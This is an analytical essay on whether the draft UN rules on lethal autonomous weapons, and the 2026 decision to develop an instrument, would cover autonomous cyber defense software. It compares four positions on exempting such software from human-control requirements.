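Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons whose effects are excessively cruel or indiscriminate. A group of government experts worked on a draft of possible rules. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of December 18, 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that combines one or more weapons with other technology and can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator stepping in.

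Phalanx in automatic mode fits this description. The draft has no exemption for defensive weapons, and a weapon that only destroys objects can still count as lethal. As written, the draft would regulate Phalanx but not ban it. The experts left open "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", so an exception for point defense could still be added.

The draft doesn't mention cyber tools. Whether it covers them depends largely on the meaning of "weapon", which it doesn't define. Software that isolates a company's laptop is hardly a weapon, and the draft's rules are based on the laws of war, which don't apply to ordinary crime. A military program that selected and wrecked an enemy's power-grid computers during a war is much harder to classify. Vignard notes that the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon wouldn't automatically exclude such a program, and that a cyber operation could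 have lethal effects.

If the draft did apply, some of its recommendations would suit defensive software well. States should limit the types of targets and the duration, area and number of engagements, much as a company might cap the accounts its software can disable. They should also be able to switch a system off in time. Two other recommendations would be harder to follow. A system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly on its own, including through real-time machine learning, but some defensive software is useful because it adapts. States should also restrict these weapons to military objects, but an attacker's relay is often a civilian's hijacked computer. The ICRC (2026) wants a stricter limit, to objects that are military by nature, which would rule out almost any server in a hospital, home or commercial data center.

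In practice, the Geneva talks have been about physical weapons. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a UNIDIR manual of scenarios for delegates that covers air, land and sea. Governments have discussed cyber operations in separate UN groups, usually through different officials. Vignard found that the cyber groups had not discussed human control, a central topic in the weapons talks. At the time, the cyber talks were closed meetings of 15 to 25 states. They have since opened to all UN members but remain separate from the weapons talks.

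The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to their chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript. Türkiye agreed to the report but said that references to human control and judgment shouldn't be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to another transcript. Under that interpretation, human-on-the-loop supervision would be acceptable.

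### Two more years

The report went to the treaty's five-yearly Review Conference, held in Geneva from November 16 to 20. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding agreement, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains. Most countries supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the final mandate is to "develop" an instrument.

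The delegates finished early on Saturday, November 21. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two years to draw up the instrument and recommend its legal status, with a binding protocol among the options. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a UN committee had called for negotiations the month before.

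Both reactions are reasonable. After more than ten years of discussion, governments have agreed to write something, but the talks work by consensus, so any government can still block a binding result. The decision settles nothing for cyber defense before late 2028. However, Vignard warns that what governments agree about human control of weapons could shape the rules for cyber operations even if they formally leave cyber out.

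### Four positions on an exception

Current rules thus leave room for at least four positions. Each has something to be said for it.

A general exception would let supervised software respond to any urgent attack, including by disabling computers that belong to others. Hardly anyone seems to defend this without qualification, but the idea has some merit because stopping the source of an attack also protects its other victims. Denning and Strawser similarly argue that a missile defense covering only military bases would be less just than one that also covered cities. But the software would act before anyone could attribute the attack, and two such systems could escalate against each other. Defenders can also protect others by sharing the attacker's address, without entering anyone's computer.

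An exception for internal responses preserves machine speed where cyber defense most resembles point defense. The organization that chose the software bears most of the harm from its mistakes, and US military doctrine already draws a similar line. But an internal response can still be disastrous, for example if it shuts down a hospital's records. Internal networks also differ greatly in how many people depend on them. A dentist's office has a few computers, while Cloudflare's network carries traffic for a large part of the web, so an internal mistake there can take down thousands of other companies' sites. A sensible exception would have to limit how many people a response can affect as well as where the software can act.

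Case-by-case approval can mean that a person approves each action, or each kind of action beforehand. Approving each action works against a botnet that has been running for years but is too slow to stop an intruder who needs half a minute. Approving a kind of action beforehand, as a court did for the Coreflood stop command, allows a much faster response, but the approver can't know what will be on the other computer when the action is taken.

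The last position is to grant no exception. Under a system like the Pentagon's, cyber defenses would then face the same senior review as other autonomous weapons, and those that passed could still act by themselves. A senior official would have to take responsibility for each system, which seems valuable given how often false alarms have made automated defenders do more harm than good in tests.

Defensive software changes too often for the Pentagon's most senior officials to review every significant change themselves. Suppose a vendor makes ten such changes a day and each takes two hours to review. That adds up to 7,300 hours a year, enough work for about four full-time reviewers. A vendor could afford those reviewers, but the officials would have to approve the system once and delegate approval of its updates. An update can still cause a serious failure, as one did in the CrowdStrike outage.

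| Position | Isolate one of the company's laptops | Disconnect a hospital's own records | Disable a hijacked server abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| General exception | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Internal responses only | Automatic | Automatic, unless a limit on harm applies | A person decides |
| Approval of each action | A person decides | A person decides | A person decides |
| Approval of each kind of action | Automatic once approved | Automatic once approved, which seems unlikely | Automatic once approved, if the law allows it |
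| No exception | Automatic after full review | Automatic after full review | Automatic after full review, if the law allows it |

The positions differ most on the foreign server and least on the laptop, which all of them would allow to be isolated without waiting for a person, except the one that requires approval of each action. The hospital's records are a hard case for all of them, because the response is internal and urgent but may hurt patients, who had no say in the choice of software.
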